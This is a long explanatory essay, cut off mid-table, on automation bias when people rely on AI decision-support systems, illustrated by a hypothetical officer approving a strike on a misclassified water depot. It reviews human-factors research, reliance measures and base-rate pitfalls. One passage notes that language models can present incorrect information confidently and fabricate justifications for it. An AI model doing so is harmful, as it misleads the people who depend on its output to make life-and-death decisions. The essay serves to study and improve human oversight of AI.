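# Automation bias when decision makers misunderstand an AI system's limits

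## Decision steps, and what it means to hand one to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. It can affect anyone who uses software to make decisions, and it matters more now that armies, police forces and hospitals use AI for parts of decisions that people used to make entirely themselves, such as identifying a building or judging whether a scan shows a tumour. A person usually still makes the final decision, but may not know in which cases the software fails, and so may accept a mistake that they would have questioned from a colleague.

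In a hypothetical case, an officer on a night shift receives a satellite image with a walled compound outlined in red. The outline is labelled "military" with the figure 0.91, and a short paragraph underneath describes a probable command post. She has about four minutes to decide. The compound belongs to the regional water authority, which parks its lorries in the yard and keeps a radio mast on the roof. The software mislabelled it because the developers trained it on pictures from another country, where nearly every walled yard with lorries and a mast was a barracks. The officer does not know this. If a lieutenant had told her the compound was military, she would have asked how he knew, but she may not question the software's label in the same way.

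### The steps behind one approval

The officer's approval comes near the end of a longer decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such decisions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may do all of the analysis and none of the action. Analysis and selection are worth splitting further. Analysis includes classifying, which puts a case into a category such as "military site" or "civilian building", and assessing, which works out what the category implies. Selection includes choosing among options and authorising the choice.

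| Stage | Decision step | In the officer's case | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting data | A satellite photographs the district | Machine |
| Analysing information | Classifying | The compound goes into the category "military" | Machine |
| Analysing information | Assessing | The compound becomes a "probable command post" | Machine |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing | Strike, look again or do nothing | Officer, among the options on the screen |
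| Selecting a decision | Authorising | The officer approves or refuses | Officer |
| Carrying out the decision | Acting | An aircraft releases a weapon | Crew and machine |

Classification comes early, and every later step depends on it. A careful estimate of what the enemy would lose with this command post is worthless if the place is actually a water depot. The classification also matters legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must judge whether an object is a lawful target and that no technical indicator can replace that judgment. It takes this position in the observations that open *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel.

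People do not always work through the stages in order. In a reply to Kaber's comments on models of this kind, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions diverge from real-life observations. An experienced officer may start from a hunch about a building and look for data afterwards. The scheme can still be used more narrowly, to identify who or what did each piece of work.

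### How a label gets onto the screen

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends an action and leaves the final decision to a person. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, distinguish it from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds, where no person uses the output to make a decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. In a system built on hand-written rules, an engineer can point to the rule that produced an answer. Machine learning replaces those rules with patterns that the software extracts from examples.

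A trained classifier is the simplest case. It takes a patch of the satellite image, stored as a grid of numbers, and computes a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which rises with the patch's resemblance to training pictures that people had labelled "military". If the score is at or above a threshold that somebody set in advance, the patch is labelled "military"; otherwise it is labelled "civilian". The water depot scored 0.91, so it appears in red with a threshold of 0.80, but with a threshold of 0.95 the system would not have flagged it to the officer.

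Setting the threshold is therefore a decision. A low threshold finds more barracks but also marks more depots, and whoever set it decided how many wrongly marked civilian buildings to accept for each military site found. The officer may not know who that was. The score is also easy to misread. A value of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance that the compound is military only if the developers have checked scores against the truth in places like this one, and the real chance also depends on how rare military buildings are in the district. A classifier with two categories must put every building in one of them, so it cannot return "water depot".

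A model that classifies images by their resemblance to its training images is unreliable in places that look different. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see that performance has dropped.

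A large language model takes in text, such as intercepted messages, patrol reports and the output of other software, and generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise such models for writing briefings and draft reports. The output is fluent staff prose, usually with no score and no threshold that anyone could inspect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. An error in a generated briefing may therefore come with supporting reasons, unlike a classifier's wrong label.

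Products on the market combine the two. Wood and colleagues describe one, Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, largely from the company's own claims. Vision models detect vehicles and structures, language software sifts text, and users ask questions in plain English. In such a chain, "military, 0.91" can become "the military compound" in the next document, without the number. The ICRC describes a related shift from systems that classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle to systems that predict with "85% confidence" that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommend long-range artillery. The latter systems combine classifying, assessing and choosing in one output.

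### Offloading, open and hidden

Offloading here means handing a decision step to a machine so that the person no longer performs it. The term is broader in psychology. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, and gives examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. This section concerns decisions in which a machine has done a whole step and a person is responsible for the outcome.

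A person who consults a tool still performs the decision step. If the officer studies the image, concludes that the compound could be a depot and only then looks at the label, she has classified it herself and used the label as a second opinion. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "autonomous" use, in which people compare AI output with their own reasoning, from "dependent" use, in which they accept it with minimal evaluation. The software and screen can be identical in both cases, so an inspector who examined only the equipment could not tell which kind of use had taken place.

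Delegating authority is different from offloading work. A commander who authorises a captain to approve strikes in one sector transfers the right to decide, within known limits, and the captain answers for its use. The officer who offloads work keeps that right, so she still decides about the compound even though she has not done the most important part of the decision herself.

Defenders of offloading often cite the calculator, with some justice. It takes over the arithmetic, but its users know that a digit may be mistyped or a result rounded. They understand its error pattern, meaning the kinds of case in which a system fails and how often. They also still work through the problem themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students who used generative AI for mathematics, argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made work much more efficient without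 the decline in retained knowledge it found for generative AI, because the earlier tools left the reasoning to the student. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also distinguishes handing over a task, such as having a chatbot draft a reply, from handing over part of what one holds to be true by taking a belief-laden judgment from it. The judgment that a building is military belongs to the second kind, and people act on it.

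Some tasks are better left to a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from American aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" and to monitor the launch closely. The navy has formally handed over a narrow, repeatable task to a system whose behaviour it knows well. Labelling compounds in an unfamiliar country meets few of those conditions.

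These examples all assume that the person in charge knows a machine was involved. In open offloading she does, because the screen shows where the label came from. In hidden offloading, a subordinate uses AI without her knowledge. Suppose an analyst has forty patrol reports to summarise before six in the morning. He pastes them into a language model, tidies the result and sends it up under his own name. The officer has known him for two years and reads it as his work, so she applies checks that suit a person, such as his record and how sure he sounded. If she asks why he called a compound a command post, he may look for a reason only then, since he never had one. The use of AI can also be hidden without anyone taking a shortcut, as when a classifier produced a database entry years ago, nobody recorded its origin, and it now looks like an analyst's finding.

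Hidden offloading is hard to count, but general-purpose tools make it easy to do. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify units, analyse intelligence and propose courses of action in one conversation. They expect operators to push such systems beyond their validated uses if there are no clear boundaries around what developers have tested. An officer who does not know that a language model was used cannot ask whether anyone tested it for that task.

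### Why approval does not preserve judgment

Keeping a human "in the loop" means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Kahn argues that this usual reassurance gives a false sense of security, because placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. The order of the steps explains why.

Suppose the officer's district has 4,000 buildings and the classifier marks 60 of them as military. She can refuse any of the 60, but she never sees the other 3,940, so her veto can't help if a real command post is among them. The label also limits her choices about the marked buildings. For a building marked "military", she is asked about timing and choice of weapon, and may not be offered the option of sending someone to look at the gate. Whoever or whatever classifies the buildings therefore also determines which options she sees. Wood and colleagues raise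 the same concern when they point to framing effects, the well-documented finding that how a choice is presented changes what people choose.

Spending four minutes on each of 60 buildings takes four hours. Holland Michel reports estimates that work on finding and analysing targets could shrink from hours to minutes, and some of it from minutes to seconds. He also argues that when a system merges steps that each once involved a person, the last human can be left with one question, whether to rely on the system, and that each merged step makes this question harder. The ICRC calls the result a "rubber stamp" trap. In the older process, a lieutenant, an imagery analyst and a lawyer might each have stopped the water depot from being targeted.

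An approval can still be worth something. Under the ICRC's conditions, users must understand the system's limits in the circumstances at hand, be able to check its output against another source, and have the time to deliberate and the practical freedom to disregard it. An officer with a second photograph and an hour to spare might well notice the water tankers, but a system can be described as having a "human in the loop" even if she has neither.

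### Bainbridge's ironies

The hope that a person can supervise a machine and catch its errors is much older than current AI, and so is the best-known argument against it. Writing about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

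Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be able to run the process well. Operators lose knowledge as well as dexterity, because people recall easily what they recall often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator who steps in suddenly also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

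Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deepest objection was that if engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the human has no standard for deciding that the computer is wrong. She called this an "impossible task". One remedy she considered was to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

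Bainbridge's argument also applies to the officer, whose position is worse in one respect. After three years, the officer has read thousands of labels but has seldom worked out from a raw image what a compound was. She is needed when the model fails, and those cases may be unusual for her too. Bainbridge also asked that automatic systems "fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a fault until it is out of hand. A plant that drifts off course eventually trips an alarm, but a water depot labelled "military" looks on the screen exactly like a barracks with the same label. If nobody visits the ruins, the person who approved the strike never learns of the mistake.

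*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from scattered studies. Where a plant can fail within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response with no human involved, so the paper does not condemn automation. But she concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the operators who stand by, even though such systems are usually bought to save money.

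### What later research adds

Risko and Gilbert asked what leads people to offload mental work and how doing so affects them. Their account is metacognitive, meaning that it explains offloading by what people believe about their own thinking. If these beliefs guide the choice, people will offload in the wrong cases when they misjudge themselves or the tool.

Generative AI lets people hand over reasoning and evaluation as well as remembering and calculating. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for the extreme form, in which people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles designed to reward people who distrust their first intuition. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), one group worked alone and another could consult a chatbot, which the researchers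 had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Accuracy fell to roughly 31 per cent when the advice was faulty, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the chatbot also raised confidence, even after errors. Time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback changed overall performance, but Shaw and Nave found that faulty advice lowered accuracy under all of these conditions. Solving puzzles is very different from targeting, and the participants had no professional training to draw on, but they had all the information they needed to find the answer, which the officer does not.

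The user may not notice the change. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 students and early-career knowledge workers in three waves and found that dependent and autonomous use brought comparable benefits at the time, but dependent use was associated with poorer independent judgment later. The data are self-reported and correlational, so they cannot show that dependent use caused the poorer judgment, but they suggest that feeling helped is weak evidence of safe use. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* proposes a related test based on whether a person hands over a particular operation deliberately, aware of what they have given up and why, or out of habit.

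Offloading can also free attention for more valuable work. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* points out that a tool that outlines a dense article leaves its reader more capacity to compare claims and check assumptions. An officer whose software has sorted 4,000 buildings could, in principle, spend the night on the doubtful ones, but whether she does depends on what her superiors do with the time saved.

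Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures that would separate the good outcome from the bad. Let Q_H be the performance of the person alone, Q_A that of the machine alone and Q_HA that of the two together. The gain from working together is

(Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A),

which is positive only if the pair beats the better of its two members. If an analyst classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, the software 90 and the pair 88, the result is about −0.02, and the analyst's presence has made things slightly worse. A further measure, the drift rate, tracks the change in Q_H over time in tests with the software switched off. An analyst who falls from 80 correct images to 72 in a year has a drift of −8 images a year, which is Bainbridge's worry in a form that an army could measure.

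Di Santi and Florida have tried these measures only in a computer simulation. In the basic version, the person and machine together never did better than the better of the two alone, even when the loss of human skill was set to zero. A gain became possible only after they added a term that let the person's remaining skill contribute to the joint answer. They built that result into the model, so it proves nothing about real staffs, but it does describe the officer's position. She may still be able to tell a depot from a barracks, but a screen that offers her only "approve" and "refuse", with four minutes to choose, makes little use of that ability.

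## Automation bias, and what it is not

The officer shows automation bias in approving a strike on the water depot if she neglects contrary evidence she could have checked. For example, the same folder might hold a second photograph of the compound, with water tankers plainly visible in the yard, that she doesn't open before approving. If she has only the label and one ambiguous image, she makes the same mistake with the same consequences, but it isn't automation bias because she has no contrary evidence to neglect.

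### Errors of commission and omission

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation with NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the idea of automation bias in 1996. Two years later, in *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues traced the errors of automation bias to people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort.

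An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude when no alert sounds, even though the altimeter and the flight plan plainly disagree. The officer who approves the water depot without opening the second photograph commits an error of commission. Missing a real command post among the unmarked buildings would be an error of omission only if her screen let her look at them.

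One of the earliest studies, Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), put pilots through a simulated engine emergency in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. A quarter of the pilots would probably have made the error anyway, and the automated list accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues warned that more automatic checklists would discourage pilots from gathering information. Pilots who work through a paper list have to look at the gauges and compare what they see, but they have less to discuss when the list already contains an answer.

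Professionals may not know that they show automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert, but later said that such an alert alone would not be enough reason to do so. If an army asks its officers whether they check the software's labels, they may likewise give a sincere but wrong answer.

### The simulated-flight experiment

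People also miss things without automation, so a fair test needs a group that does the same task unaided. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared a group that had automation with one that did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong or miss events, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

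The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
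| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen each time. The figure for missed events may be too low, because Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event.

The 1999 abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group gave about five more correct responses. On average, the aid added about 13 correct responses per 100 events when it was right, and reduced them by about 52 per 100 when it was wrong or silent. At those rates, an aid that failed on roughly a fifth of all events would have brought no overall benefit, assuming participants treated it the same way. This calculation gives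 every event equal weight, although a missed waypoint matters much less than a missed engine fire.

Armies and airlines often rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. Skitka tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the people who worked alone. Neither instructing participants to verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen made a measurable difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

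All of these participants were students using a simple simulator, with only course credit at stake. But expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 study of airline pilots, in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Complacency, anchoring, ignorance and aversion

Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey described it as poorer detection of malfunctions when automation is running than when people do the job by hand. Complacency concerns how people watch a machine rather than what they decide, which is the concern of automation bias. The two overlap. An operator who has stopped checking a gauge is complacent, and if he then misses a fault because no alarm sounded, he has also made an error of omission. Errors of commission are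 easier to separate from complacency, because a person who follows a wrong instruction may have been watching the machine closely. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as reading a heart trace or searching a scan for cancer, although researchers had long attributed it to divided attention.

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgment, whatever its source. A doctor who hears "pneumonia" from a colleague before examining a patient may anchor on it as firmly as on a diagnosis from software. An experimenter can separate anchoring from automation bias by keeping the advice the same and changing only its stated source. Jovchevski and colleagues describe such a test, which Klingbeil and colleagues published in 2024. Participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing that person's earlier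 choices. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did so when advice to cooperate carried an AI label. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect, though anchoring alone would have had an effect under either label.

Ignorance also differs from automation bias, although the two can look the same from outside. Jovchevski and colleagues treat evidence as accessible if a person with the right training, making a proper effort, could recognise that it contradicts the cue. A file that takes an hour to retrieve is not accessible to an officer who has four minutes. They apply this condition to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some of these targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the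 analysts had no time to verify the names, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use, not automation bias. On that reading, much of the responsibility moves from the analysts to whoever set the pace.

People may also follow a system they do not trust because doing so is safer for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software for predicting reoffending particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who depart from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers". An officer who approves the depot because refusing would require a written justification has a similar motive. Teaching her about automation bias would change little, since she already doubts the label.

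Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject sound automated advice that they would have accepted from a person. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues documenting people who turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even where it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Suppose the officer learns on Monday that the "barracks" was a water depot. On Tuesday the software correctly marks another building as a hospital, and she overrules it because she no longer believes its labels. The same person can therefore make both errors within a week, and a safeguard that merely made her reject more labels would reduce automation bias by increasing algorithm aversion.

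### Weak and strong bias

Psychologists have explained automation bias in two main ways. One is that people avoid mental work when they can, and an automated cue lets them skip it. The other is overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Participants who were told why the aid might err trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

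The flight experiment does not fully fit either explanation. The aid was correct in 94 per cent of its announcements and instructions, but participants estimated about 82 per cent, so they followed its wrong instructions despite underestimating its accuracy. This favours economy of effort. However, participants who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors, as did those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility. Feeling able to off-load responsibility had a correlation of 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission. Participants answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done.

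Jovchevski and colleagues, in *Philosophy & Technology*, use the two explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the cue, or its absence, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the cue anyway. The officer who never opens the second photograph shows the weak form. She shows the strong form if she opens it, sees the tankers, thinks "that looks like a water depot" and approves because the software displays 0.91.

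Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an experiment in which medical students used prescribing software. Students given wrong advice looked up less of the information that would have exposed it. A military case comes closer to the strong form. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

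The two forms deserve different kinds of blame. Weak bias is a form of negligence. The officer did not intend to harm anyone, but her role required care, and she should have looked at the photograph available to her. She was not negligent if her superiors gave her one hour to check 60 buildings, because she then had no fair chance to look.

An officer who shows the strong form did look, so she cannot be negligent in the same way. Jovchevski and colleagues charge her with epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They argue that this interferes with her autonomy and with her duty to exercise human judgment when lives are at stake. In some cases she acts on a belief that contradicts something else she believes and could easily recall, here that the yard is full of water tankers. An institution that cultivates excessive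 trust in its systems can leave people unable to see themselves as entitled to decide. If that is right, the institution shares the blame for strong bias even when it has given its staff enough time and evidence.

It may be hard to tell which form has occurred. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make errors of commission give contrary information too little weight or fail to take it in. A computer log can prove that the officer opened the photograph at 02:14, but not that she noticed the tankers. The strike does the same damage in either case, so "weak" and "strong" describe only how far the person engaged with the evidence.

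### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance can be measured simply as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and found that ten of them took this approach. Its weakness is that it counts all agreement with the advice as influence, even when the person would have made the same decision without it.

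Suppose an analyst sees 100 images that the software has labelled wrongly. Before seeing the labels, he gets 60 of the images right and makes the same mistake as the software on the other 40. After seeing them, he keeps those 40 wrong answers and switches to the wrong label on 12 of the 60. By the simple measure, his over-reliance is 52 per cent, but he had made 40 of those 52 mistakes before he saw any label. The software changed his mind on only 12 of the 60 images he had first got right, which is 20 per cent.

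For this reason, another ten of the studies record a first answer, show the advice and then let the person change the answer. They count only cases in which wrong advice followed a correct first answer or correct advice followed a wrong one, because only then could following the advice change whether the person was right.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Simple measure | Measure based on the first answer |
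|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
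| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The second method yields two figures. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that a person keeps when the advice is wrong. For the analyst, this is 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the advice is right. A person with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100 per cent on both. Someone who always follows the software scores zero on the first and 100 per cent on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

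Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study, because participants who have committed to an answer have already examined the evidence. The method therefore removes much of the opportunity for weak bias and mostly measures the strong form. The officer, by contrast, sees the red outline before she has formed any view of the compound. Of the 22 studies, 20 used this two-step procedure at least in part, and 20 used novices, so their figures may not carry over to trained staff who see the label first. Raees and Papangelis also warn against relying on trust questionnaires, because people may report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

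### When deferring is rational

If the software performs better than the person using it, following it seems sensible. Patients defer to surgeons for the same reason, and people don't usually call that bias. Critics can therefore argue that many supposed cases of strong automation bias involve people who doubt their own judgment, have had good experience with the system, and sensibly follow it because it performs better than they do.

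Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 cases, the person would make 200 errors alone but only 50 by always deferring to the aid, so deferring is better than ignoring it. If a reasonable check would catch half of the aid's errors without rejecting any correct advice, a person who made that check would make only 25 errors. Automation bias can therefore explain at most 25 of the 50 errors made by someone who always defers. The other 25 occur because the aid is imperfect, and accepting them is not a sign of bias.

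The assumption that she rejects no correct advice is generous. Let d be the share of the aid's errors that the person catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct advice that she wrongly rejects. Her error rate is then

0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95 × f.

This is lower than 5 per cent only if f is less than d/19. If she catches half of the aid's errors, her checking helps only if she rejects fewer than 25 of its 950 correct answers. If she rejects more than 25, she would make fewer errors by deferring every time. The objection is therefore strongest when the aid is very accurate and the person's check is crude.

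Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot verify in a reasonable time. But they argue that low confidence in one's own judgment does not make every act of deference rational. They describe a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant is creditworthy but is not confident about it. The scoring software returns "high risk". The officer knows that the software's data contain too few people with irregular income from gig work, like this applicant, but he defers because the software has generally been accurate. He has enough information to see that its average accuracy across all applicants is little evidence of its accuracy for this group.

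The example is persuasive because the loan officer knows about a specific weakness. Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they judge whether trust was excessive by whether the decisions were right. They rely on an experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Those 38 errors are real harm, but 67 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The figures are compatible with experts who could not tell good advice from bad and gained about as often as they lost.

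Accepting one wrong output therefore does not prove automation bias, even when a water depot is bombed as a result. An investigator would have to find out whether the officer could have checked the second photograph in those four minutes, and what she knew about the classifier's record on walled yards with lorries and a mast.

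## What decision makers misunderstand, and how a distorted classification gets through

Suppose the officer knows that the developers tested the classifier and found it 90 per cent accurate. Even if they reported that figure honestly, she can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about the compound she is assessing. The water depot labelled "military, 0.91" is a distorted classification, meaning one that is wrong, or more certain than the data support, because of how the system works. She is likely to accept it if a mistaken belief about the system makes the label look better supported than it is.

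### Overall accuracy and the base rate

The army runs the classifier over a province with 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that truly belong to a category, is 1 per cent. The system correctly classifies 90 per cent of the military sites and 90 per cent of the civilian sites, so it flags 90 military sites and 990 civilian ones as military. Only 8.3 per cent of its 1,080 flags are correct. An officer who takes "90 per cent accurate" to mean a 90 per cent chance that a flagged compound is military overestimates that chance almost elevenfold.

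Overall accuracy is an average over all 10,000 sites, and nearly all of them are civilian sites that nobody was going to attack. Software that labelled every site "civilian" would be 99 per cent accurate but would find no military sites. The officer decides only about flagged sites, so she needs to know what share of the flags are correct. The system is much more accurate than advertised on unflagged sites, since only 10 of those 8,920 are military.

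The share of correct flags also depends on how rare military sites are. Let s be the share of military sites that the system flags, c the share of civilian sites that it correctly leaves alone, and b the base rate. The share of flags that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).

When s and c are both 90 per cent and the base rate is 1 per cent, 8.3 per cent of flags are correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sites were military, half of the flags would be correct. If 5,000 were, 90 per cent would be correct, and the officer's reading of the figure would be right only in that case. Developers can easily create that condition in a laboratory by testing on equal numbers of barracks and depots. In the province, the officer sees one compound on her screen, with no reminder of the thousands of civilian sites that could have set off the same flag.

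Armies may not run a classifier on every building in a province. If earlier intelligence has narrowed the search to 200 sites, of which 80 are military, the same software flags 72 military and 12 civilian sites, so 86 per cent of its flags are correct. This is a good reason to use a classifier to confirm suspected military sites rather than to search for them. Confirmation works only if the earlier intelligence relied on different evidence from the classifier. If sites were shortlisted for their walled yards and masts, the list would consist of the kind of buildings the software tends to misclassify.

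### New places and new opponents

A performance figure applies to the place where it was measured. Suppose the army moves the classifier to a drier region, where farms and clinics also stand behind high walls. It still finds 90 per cent of the military sites but is now right on only 80 per cent of the civilian ones. It wrongly flags 1,980 civilian sites, and the share of correct flags falls to 4.3 per cent. Overall accuracy has dropped only from 90 to 80 per cent, which sounds tolerable. The total number of flags has risen from 1,080 to 2,070. An alert officer might take this increase as a warning, but a less alert one might conclude that the region has many military sites.

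An opponent can deliberately lower a classifier's performance. The ICRC expects adversaries to use deception that quickly makes training data obsolete. If the enemy learns that masts and lorries attract attention and moves them elsewhere, the classifier may find only 50 of the 100 military sites in the first region. It still flags 990 civilian sites, so the total falls only slightly, from 1,080 to 1,040. The officer has no obvious sign that the system now misses 50 military sites instead of 10.

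Military training data are often poor. CSET points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data on both friendly and enemy forces, and that sensor placement can skew the data they have. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models do not exist. A program that calculates where a shell will land can work in any country once it has the local weather, but one that predicts what people use a walled yard for may not, because that use varies between countries.

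### What the label was trained to mean

The people who chose the training examples may have defined "military" differently from the officer. She takes it to mean something she may lawfully attack, which under the law of war is an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Developers who needed thousands of training pictures quickly might have labelled every barracks on an old map as military, including some that now house refugees, and added police stations because armed men stand outside them.

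Testing may not expose this, because the same people usually label the test pictures. If 18 of the 90 supposedly correct flags in the first region mark police stations or disused barracks, the official accuracy is still 90 per cent, but she could lawfully strike only 72 of the 1,080 flagged places, or 6.7 per cent.

The ICRC observes that every decision-support system relies on assumptions about what measurable attributes mean. It says biased output could put some civilians at greater risk, including people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

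### Scores that look like probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches how often buildings with that score are military. About 90 per cent of the buildings that score about 0.9, for example, should turn out to be military. Developers can test this by grouping buildings whose status is known into bands of similar score and counting the military ones in each band. Suppose they did so on a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, and found the scores well calibrated. If inspectors later visited all 1,080 flagged sites in the province, their count might look like this.

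| Score | Flags | Average score | Military on inspection | Share military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 770 | 0.84 | 39 | 5% |
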